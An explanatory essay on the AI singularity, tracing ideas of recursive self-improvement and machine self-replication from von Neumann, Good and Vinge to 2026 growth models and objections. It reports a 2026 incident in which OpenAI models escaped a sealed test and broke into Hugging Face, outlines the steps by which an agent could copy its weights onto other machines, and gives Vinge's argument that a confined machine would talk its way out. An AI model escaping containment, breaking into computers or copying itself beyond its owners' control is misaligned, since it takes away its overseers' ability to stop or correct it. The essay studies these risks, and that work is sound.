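# The AI singularity as self-replication beyond human control and understanding

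## The idea and the five claims it joins

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Most accounts rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly develop more capable AI systems. A more pessimistic version adds self-replication, in which an AI system creates a separate running copy of itself without human help. In this version, the copies spread across cheap, common computers, and people can no longer control the systems or understand what they do.

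Runaway improvement and self-copying are separate ideas, and neither implies the other. The idea of runaway improvement grew out of a conversation about technology in general, while the idea of self-copying machines began as a problem in mathematical logic.

### Runaway improvement

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician who had helped to found computer science. Ulam, his friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as people know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly and the usual rules no longer apply to it. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of the conversation and does not concern thinking machines. Ulam also wrote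 that most of von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War came true, but that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war did not happen.

The statistician I. J. Good added thinking machines to the idea. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, observed that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

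The early steps follow from the definition, so most of the doubt is about the last one. A machine that can design a better machine might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to do it. If each round brings a smaller gain and takes more effort, the process fades out, and we can use growth equations to work out exactly when that happens. The argument also needs only one part of the definition, skill at designing machines, so a system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else could in principle start the loop.

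Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is often left out. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a web page of quotations on organism.earth, ends the sentence just before it. The omission makes the passage read as a promise, when Good's claim depends on whether the machine cooperates. Good was still hopeful, and his 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1959 he had thought either a utopia or the extermination of the human race possible, and considered it important above all to give the machines the aim of serving people.

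I. J. Good wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. He was more accurate about design, expecting vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of current systems. He declined to guess what principles later machines, made by other machines, would run on. This was an early form of the worry that nobody will understand them.

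Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. These would speed up all progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, in a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. AI was only one of his four routes to such intelligence, along with computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

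Vinge did not believe Good's condition would hold. He thought such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Confining it would also fail, he argued, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to its release. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able than rivals without them, and competition would favour the rivals. Vinge argued by analogy and offered no measurements. He did say that a levelling off in hardware performance would count against his view. This would happen if people could not automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware, and the runaway would then never come.

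By the 2000s the word had several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted them into three:

- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and in the strong version it follows curves smooth enough for people to date inventions in advance. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. His dates, according to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, are about 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and about 2045 for a merging of human and machine intelligence.
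- Intelligence explosion: Good's process, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still.
- Event horizon: Vinge's thesis that prediction fails once minds smarter than ours are at work, because anyone who could foresee their moves would have to be as smart as they are.

Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these ideas support one another, while the strong versions conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099 assumes that we can predict that far ahead, which contradicts the event horizon claim, and that no intelligence explosion will disrupt the trend before then. Steady exponential growth in chip performance is evidence for accelerating change, but it does not show that machines are designing their successors or that the future has become unpredictable.

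### Machines that copy themselves

In his September 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, ten years before Ulam's obituary, von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine exactly like itself. He imagined large numbers of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, floating in a reservoir. Self-copying seems to require an endless series of plans, because a machine that builds from a plan would need a plan of itself, and that plan would have to include a plan of the plan.

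Von Neumann's way out was to use the plan twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as an object to copy:

1. Machine A takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
2. Machine B takes any description and makes a duplicate of it, as a tape copier would, whatever the tape contains.
3. A controller, C, makes A build the machine, makes B duplicate the description, puts the duplicate inside the new machine and releases it.
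4. Call A, B and C together D. Write a description of D and insert it into D. The result, E, now builds a new D, supplies it with the same description, and so produces another E.

The description needs to cover only D, not itself, which avoids the regress. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. A random change in the description will usually be fatal to the offspring. But the description can also cover an extra product that the machine makes, and a change in that part results in a machine that still reproduces but makes something different.

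According to the history *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that could pass on inheritable changes as well as copy themselves, so he set aside trivial cases such as the growth of crystals. The 1948 lecture closes with the conjecture that below some minimum level of complexity, a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, while above that level it can build its equal or even something more complex. The conjecture connects copying with improvement, but only as logical possibilities. Von Neumann did not say how fast the process would go, and he gave no reason to expect it to start by itself.

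Self-replication became a public fear with an essay in *Wired* magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. He wrote that the three technologies share an "amplifying factor", self-replication, through which one robot can become many, whereas a bomb blows up only once. He thought this made them more dangerous than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He also feared that individuals or small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials.

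Joy proposed giving up research on such technologies. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that their development was inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

Joy had physical replicators in mind. He knew computer networks best, and he called copying inside them a nuisance. An AI system that spreads is a program, so it belongs to the kind of replication that worried him least. If it is more dangerous than the programs he knew, the reason must be what each copy can do once it arrives.

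### What there is to copy

An AI model of the current kind is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. What the function does depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training sets the weights. A program runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. Inference means running the trained model to get output. It needs far less computing power than training and doesn't change the weights. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, illustrates this with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models escaped a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model that broke in was unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing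 from it.

On its own, a model produces output and stops. A harness is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and feeds the results of each step back in as the next input. An agent is a model connected to tools in this way so that it can act over many steps.

The weights are stored on a disk as a file. Eight billion weights at two bytes each come to 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who can read the file can copy it exactly, at almost no cost, and the copy can do everything the original can without being trained again. Each new human expert, by contrast, has to be trained from the beginning, which takes decades.

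The main obstacle to an AI agent copying itself is access to its model's weights. Companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and send customers only the output. An agent built on such a model may have its harness on a different computer from the weights. It can copy the harness freely, but the copy will still depend on the company's servers. Open-weight models remove this obstacle because anyone may download and run their weights.

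Von Neumann's scheme fits AI systems quite well. A computer runs the weights during inference and copies them as a file without interpreting them. The reservoir of floating parts corresponds to the world's existing computers. The scheme doesn't fit the hardware, because weights contain no instructions for building a computer. An AI system can spread only to existing machines that it can get into and that have enough memory and speed to run it.

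Copying and improving therefore call for different abilities, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. To copy itself, an agent has to find a suitable machine, gain access, move the files, install the right software and start it. This is system administration, plus breaking into the machine if its owner has not agreed. It doesn't require understanding why the model works. A computer worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by copying itself, does it without any intelligence. To improve AI, a system has to discover something nobody yet knows, such as a better training method, test it, and then obtain the computing power for a new training run.

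However, each ability could strengthen the other. Ten thousand copies of a model that can do useful research are worth more than one, since they can try different ideas at the same time, and copies on other people's machines would add computing power that nobody had to buy. A more capable model should also be better at breaking into computers and at earning or stealing the money to rent them. Better methods may also make a model of a given ability small enough to run on an ordinary machine. Analogies with evolution need caution, because copies of a file are identical and give selection no variation to act on unless something changes the weights, which means more training.

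### The five claims

Taken apart, the fear consists of five claims:

1. Runaway improvement: AI systems improve AI systems, and the pace keeps rising.
2. Unaided copying: an AI system can set up running copies of itself without human help.
3. Cheap running: the copies work on inexpensive and widespread hardware.
4. Loss of control: nobody can stop them.
5. Loss of understanding: nobody can explain or follow what they do.

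Runaway improvement and unaided copying can each occur without the other. A company could take recursive self-improvement a long way inside its own data centres, with staff starting every training run and no copy leaving them. A fairly weak model could also spread across the internet without ever improving.

How much self-copying matters depends on the hardware a model needs. If it needs a rack of specialised chips, its copies can run in few places, and the owners of those places are likely to notice the electricity use. If it runs on a laptop, its copies can run in a great many places. Models that need little hardware already spread with human help, because people choose to download and run open-weight models.

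The AI systems that improve fastest may not be the ones that spread fastest, a possibility the usual story leaves out. Runaway improvement would probably happen first in the largest data centres, with the largest models, which are the hardest to run elsewhere. Models that fit on common hardware tend to be less capable, though rapid progress in efficiency could close that gap.

People could lose control of AI in more than one way. An AI system that can copy itself and is cheap to run could become a replicator, which keeps copying itself onto more machines outside its owner's control, until there are too many copies for anyone to find. A single system could also escape control without copying itself, if it improved enough to outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it. Neither outcome is inevitable, because defenders also have AI systems, and copies need machines, power and network connections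 that other people own.

Understanding a system is different from controlling it. Engineers can read every line of a worm's code and still fail to stop it from spreading, and they routinely switch off models they don't understand. Not understanding a system does make it harder to control, because a person who can't tell what it is about to do will often intervene too late. But understanding could be completely lost today, even for a model that nobody has copied and that never improves.

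The whole story is true only if all five claims are, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. But serious harm would not require all five. Losing control of one very capable system would be grave even if it never copied itself, and a replicator could do a lot of damage without an intelligence explosion.

### The dispute of 2026

On 22 July 2026, Elon Musk posted, "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more cautious in May, saying humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity.

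According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk's evidence was that AI systems had hacked outside computers and solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. These are large advances in what AI can do, but neither involves a machine designing its successor. Altman had been more precise a year earlier, in a June 2025 essay that Shivam quotes. The essay described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code with complete autonomy.

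Riemer and Peter rejected Altman's view in their University of Sydney article. They wrote that a singularity, as Vinge defined it, requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and a machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, and that current AI provides neither. Its weights are frozen, so a smarter model requires a new training run, with data that people have selected and tens of thousands of specialist chips. They grant that models generate training data and write code for the software around them, but people start every such loop.

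The point about frozen weights is correct, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's machine designs a better machine rather than rewriting itself, and models with frozen weights could do the same, each building the next. It matters more how much of that work AI systems do, and whether the remaining human work limits the speed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, while AI had begun to automate parts of the research.

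Riemer and Peter's other objection is that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. This counts against any definition that depends on machines "surpassing" people in general, but not against the narrower version of Good's argument, which requires only that machines be better than people at building AI. Riemer and Peter add that a model has no goals of its own, because an agent's goal is stored outside the model and the harness has to supply it again at every step. This makes little difference for self-replication, since a computer worm replicates without having goals, and an agent that copies its harness also copies the stored goal.

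A shared definition would not end the quarrel, which is only partly about vocabulary. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts agreed on the test for a singularity but disagreed on whether the world had met it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that anyone would notice the moment. In remarks reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared it to falling into a black hole, where everything looks the same after the traveller crosses the point of no return. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in 2026, but also a large gap. Using a current model is like having a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day in the job, because the model does not keep learning from its work.

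## Mathematical models of runaway self-improvement

Good's intelligence explosion depends on the size and pace of the improvements, which growth equations express as quantities. The equations can show how strong the feedback would have to be to cause an explosion, but not that AI will start to improve itself. Researchers can then try to measure how strong the feedback is.

### The growth equation

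Let A stand for the capability of AI systems on some scale. In the simplest model, A grows at a rate that depends only on its present size:

dA/dt = cA^p

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, c sets the overall speed, and p describes how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, cA^(p−1), which is the growth in percentage terms. There are three cases:

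- p below 1: relative growth slows as A rises. A never stops growing, but each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last.
- p equal to 1: relative growth stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- p above 1: relative growth rises with A, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. The curve climbs towards a vertical line, or vertical asymptote, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

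If A starts at 1, the date in the third case comes after 1/(c(p−1)) years. With c = 0.5 a year and p = 1.5, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or 4 years. The table compares this result with those for two lower values of p and the same c.

| Years elapsed | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
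| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After a year, the three curves are within 14% of one another, which is too close to tell them apart reliably with noisy measurements of AI capability. The difference becomes obvious only after most of the four years have passed.

Few people who work with these models expect a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats the asymptote as a sign that the model must fail before the asymptote's date. Growth would then level off into an S-shaped curve. The model could still be good, because even a few years of accurate fit might cover a very large range of capability.

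### Where the exponent comes from

The value of p depends on two opposing effects, which economists modelled long before anyone applied them to AI. In a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour and A is the stock of existing ideas. λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is positive when ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1−β, which is below 1, so there is no explosion.

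If AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently their software uses computing power, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. L then grows in proportion to A, and p becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6, for example, growth explodes when β is 0.4 (p = 1.2) and fades when β is 0.8 (p = 0.8). Ord points out that this strictly models an efficiency explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer.

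Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies strategic questions raised by advanced AI, frames the same condition as an empirical question: when cumulative software research effort doubles, how many times does software efficiency double? The answer is λ/β, the return to research. If it is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce produces more than one doubling of software efficiency, which enlarges the workforce by more than the previous round did. If it is below 1, each round is weaker than the one before. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) judged from past rates of progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

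How far and how fast the process would go depends on more than whether the return is above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulated the process with three further unknowns: the initial speed-up from automating research, the losses when many AI researchers work in parallel, and the distance to the physical limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These estimates assume that AI has already automated AI research.

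Feedback loops can also extend beyond software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled a whole economy in which research in one sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their plainer account for general readers, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks if every sector automates equally. Automating a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in producing final goods, because returns have diminished much less in hardware.

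The 13% figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that abundant AI output can make up for slow progress on tasks that only people can do. If those tasks hold everything else back, each additional AI worker adds less and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but reply that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. They also note that an economy barely past the threshold could take many decades to reach its singularity. An earlier review by the economists Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production, so that machines build more machines, would raise growth dramatically. It was more cautious than Davidson and colleagues about automating research, which it found would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

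### Why the generation time matters

These results all treat improvement as continuous. Ord's main objection is that AI systems improve in rounds, and that this makes singular growth (his term for growth with a vertical asymptote) much harder to get.

He first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. With any function f(A) in place of cA^p, the time A takes to rise by a small fixed amount is proportional to 1/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is proportional to the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value of A to infinity. There is a singularity only if that integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A, it is infinite. A then grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. Starting from 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time and 24 million after two. Growth could follow this function if A counted AI researchers and each one's contribution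 rose with the logarithm of their number because they learned a little from one another.

In continuous models, the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and small changes to the assumptions could close it. The gap is much wider when improvement proceeds in steps. A system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build the next. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement over that period is finite however large the steps are.

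Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

Suppose the first successor takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum approaches 24 months, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. If every generation adds the same fixed amount to A, however small, A becomes infinite at month 24.

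Now suppose that no generation can take less than one month. The first four still take 22.5 months in total, but each later one takes a full month, so only five are complete at month 24 and 17 at month 36. The model no longer has a singularity, but if each generation is twice as capable as its parent, A still reaches 32 times its starting value at month 24 and about 131,000 times at month 36, and it keeps doubling every month.

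A singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum, not just to keep falling. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the times tend to zero but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if the gains are enormous. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the sum is finite and tiny gains suffice. Nobody could distinguish the two sequences by observing only the first few rounds.

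Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a minimum. The loops that could feed self-improvement differ in length: seconds to redesign a harness, months to improve the main training run, and decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips. The short loops touch only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. In the course Ord sketches, growth starts at the exponential rate set by human researchers, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off.

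The choice of scale for A complicates any test of this. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant pace in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, but because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord shows that taking logarithms can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it is singular. Other changes of scale can affect whether it is singular. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making mistakes on a given set of tasks, which is unremarkable if the tasks are narrow. He therefore warns against reading too much into the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses to express ability as the length of task a model can complete.

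### The conditions for acceleration

Two papers from 2026 examine whether AI progress would speed up on its own, and for how long, rather than whether it would become infinite. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that gets faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

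In one mathematical model, progress accelerates if the product of three factors exceeds 1: the return to research, how much more research gets done when AI models become more capable, and how much more capable those models become when algorithms become more efficient. Because the factors are multiplied, a weak one can cancel a strong one. Full automation of research therefore does not guarantee an explosion, since new ideas might be too hard for the automated researchers to find.

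Cunningham and colleagues also separate capabilities that help to find better algorithms from those that are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the former, so AI might improve quickly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and slowly in messier work. The acceleration could also be brief. If AI speeds up one part of model training and not another, the slow part eventually accounts for most of the cost and the acceleration ends. Some parts are also near their limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

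Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by analogy with epidemics, which spread when each patient infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for research, χa/σ, where a is how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if this number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1.

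The reproduction number does not depend on the current speed of research. A company that spends ten times as much as another may progress much faster and still have a reproduction number below 1. A company's number may rise above 1 without any visible change on benchmarks. The delay between cycles also limits the pace of growth, as the generation time does in Ord's model. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between cycles, a small lead can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 every six months, or 1.44 a year, whatever the budget.

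An industry can also cross the threshold even if no single company does. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory would sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which measurements inside one company could miss.

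Burtsev ran simulations on both sides of the threshold. Without feedback, his model reaches an illustrative human-level mark after 24 years and a superhuman one after 96. With weak feedback that never crosses the threshold, it reaches the superhuman mark after 74 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, it reaches the two marks after 4.5 and just under 5 years, and then progress slows because the remaining ideas are hard. He chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour rather than estimating them from data, so these times are not forecasts.

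### Estimates of the returns

Cunningham and colleagues tried to put measured values into their condition. Algorithmic efficiency seems to have roughly tripled each year, meaning that reaching a given level of ability took a third as much training computation as the year before. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On these figures, acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

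Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per index point. Between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index, and its engineers reported that the latest model made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

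This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 9% is an average, and they expect the true value to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the current figure would be about 19%, well over the threshold. The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. The next table changes only one part of their calibration, the estimate of how fast algorithms improve, using the range of published estimates they collected.

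| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied return to research | Research gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, main training run only) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models, main training run only) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (value used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

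The rough 9% would be enough at the top of the range, but it would have to be more than four times as high at the bottom. The estimates also cover different stages of development, so they do not strictly measure the same thing. The growth of research effort is uncertain too, because companies do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. A return near 1 makes these uncertainties especially hard to resolve, since small errors can then change the answer.

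Ord stresses that a singularity depends on the whole future course of the returns, which no measurement over a limited period can establish, however precise. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would stay finite at every date.

### Limited computing power and harder ideas

AI systems that do research need computing power to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a million AI researchers were added without more chips, they would spend most of their time waiting for experimental results.

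How much limited computing power would slow progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which the parameter ρ measures this. With ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace of progress to only about 30 times today's. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the formula's exact limit is 2^(1/0.2), or 32. The limit falls to 4 at ρ = −0.5 and rises to about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to use changes in relative prices to estimate how far labour can replace experimental computing.

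The formula therefore gives good reason to think that a limit exists, but very little reason to believe any particular value for it. A limit of 30 would rule out a singularity from software alone but still allow a decade of progress in four months. Better algorithms can make experiments cheaper, and companies that earn more from better models can buy more chips, although building chip factories and power stations takes years. However, some algorithmic advances help only at large scale. If that is typical, new algorithms would bring little benefit until enough hardware is available.

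A separate obstacle is that new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort. Defenders of the explosion hypothesis reply that the models already include this effect through β, and that automated AI research might turn its output directly into more researchers, which past farms and chip factories did not do. This answers the claim that diminishing returns rule out an explosion in principle, but an explosion would still require a return above 1, and the evidence for that is poor.

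An explosion also requires that additional researchers be useful. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that standard models assume adding researchers always helps, however many are already working at once. No number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Whether an explosion follows depends on how fast people and machines get better at dividing up research. If that ability grows as fast as the AI workforce, the models' usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If it grows more slowly, the explosion is slower, or progress settles at a higher but steady rate.

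Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion. Automated researchers could start with the same knowledge, share code and results at once, and need no years of training. He regards these advantages as a large one-off gain that does not remove the limit. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

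### Two philosophical objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the starting assumption, sustained accelerating growth, is a very strong claim and that its supporters have not offered evidence to match. The arguments he criticizes include Nick Bostrom's 2014 claim that people and machines will apply ever more design effort to improving AI. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper, Thorstad finds that many of Bostrom's examples describe what rapid improvement would look like without showing that it will happen, and that others merely restate the hypothesis.

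The criticism fairly describes the literature of 2014. Later models improve on it by stating their assumptions as measurable quantities, but the measurements so far do not establish a singularity, and the assumption that growth follows a power of A is still made largely for convenience. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree that sustained growth towards a singularity is a strong assumption and that natural systems usually slow down long before reaching one, but add that nobody knows where AI research would start to slow. Thorstad's argument is much weaker against a temporary explosion, which needs accelerating growth for only a few years.

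In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, AI researcher François Chollet argued that a mind cannot raise its intelligence by redesigning itself, because intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings. In his view, most human ability lies outside the individual brain, in tools, books and institutions. He also argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he judged that it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the resources going into it have grown exponentially.

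The recent models do not depend on a lone machine rewriting its own code, which Chollet rightly considers a poor picture of how AI improves. Burtsev's loop runs through a research system that includes people, computers and testing procedures, and Cunningham and colleagues include data and money. The comparison with science is less decisive than it appears, because whether progress looks steady depends on the scale, as the chess example shows, and because past discoveries did not multiply the number of scientists within months.

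The rest of his objection concerns feedback from the world. An AI system can improve quickly at tasks where it can check its own answers. Other tasks lack evaluation that is as fast and reliable, which Genewein and colleagues consider one of the most plausible reasons self-improvement might stall. Physical experiments also take time, whether humans or AI systems run them. On this view, progress will probably be very uneven, with AI research among the faster areas because so much of it is done on computers.

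### Fast growth without a singularity

Whether the curve has a vertical asymptote makes little practical difference to the people in charge of AI systems. Ord gives the example of AI that speeds up research tenfold but doesn't otherwise change the shape of progress. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of advances at the old pace. Even without such a speed-up, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and better algorithms. Ordinary exponential growth at that rate would multiply it by about a thousand in three years.

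Control depends on how the generation time compares with the time people need to examine a system and respond. Suppose a thorough safety assessment takes three months. If a new generation appears every 12 months, people have nine months to act on the findings before the next one. If one appears every month, three successors will have been built on any fault in the system by the time the assessment is finished. Laws and safety research take even longer. AI could also speed up the assessments, but people would then be relying on AI systems to judge other AI systems.

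Ord describes other dangers that could arise without a singularity. A single system with harmful aims could corrupt every later system it helps build. Larger jumps between releases would take away the chance to learn from the failures of moderately capable models. A lead of a few months could give a company a far greater advantage over its rivals than it does now.

He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The possible restrictions he lists include limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels. A pause directly lengthens the time between generations, which his analysis identifies as decisive. A mandatory three months between generations would allow at most four a year, however capable the systems became, provided that every developer complied and the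 systems could not train successors elsewhere.

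## Arguments that a smarter system cannot be predicted, explained or contained

Longer gaps between generations would give people more time to examine each AI system, but that helps only if the examination can succeed. Three arguments suggest that it can't when the system is much more capable than its examiners. They rely on logic rather than observations of existing AI, so they would apply whether AI improved slowly or explosively. The limits they identify are real but narrower than people often infer.

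### Predicting a better player

Vinge met the problem behind his event horizon thesis as a writer of fiction. He once tried to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would think of. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to write, makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov:

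1. Suppose a person could always foresee Deep Blue's next move.
2. That person could play the foreseen move in every position, and so play as well as Deep Blue.
3. The person does not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. Therefore the person cannot always foresee Deep Blue's next move.

The argument is valid, even for Deep Blue's programmers, but it concerns only exact moves. The programmers knew that the program selected moves likely to lead to a win, so they could predict the result of a game better than they could predict any move in it.

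Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer assigns the same probabilities to either program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. This is because a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the observer overlooked, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

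Predicting the outcome in this way requires knowing the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but developers train current AI models and can't simply read off what the training produced. An observer may then be unsure of both the moves and the outcome. This problem is more serious than the chess example suggests, and it comes from uncertainty about goals rather than from superior intelligence.

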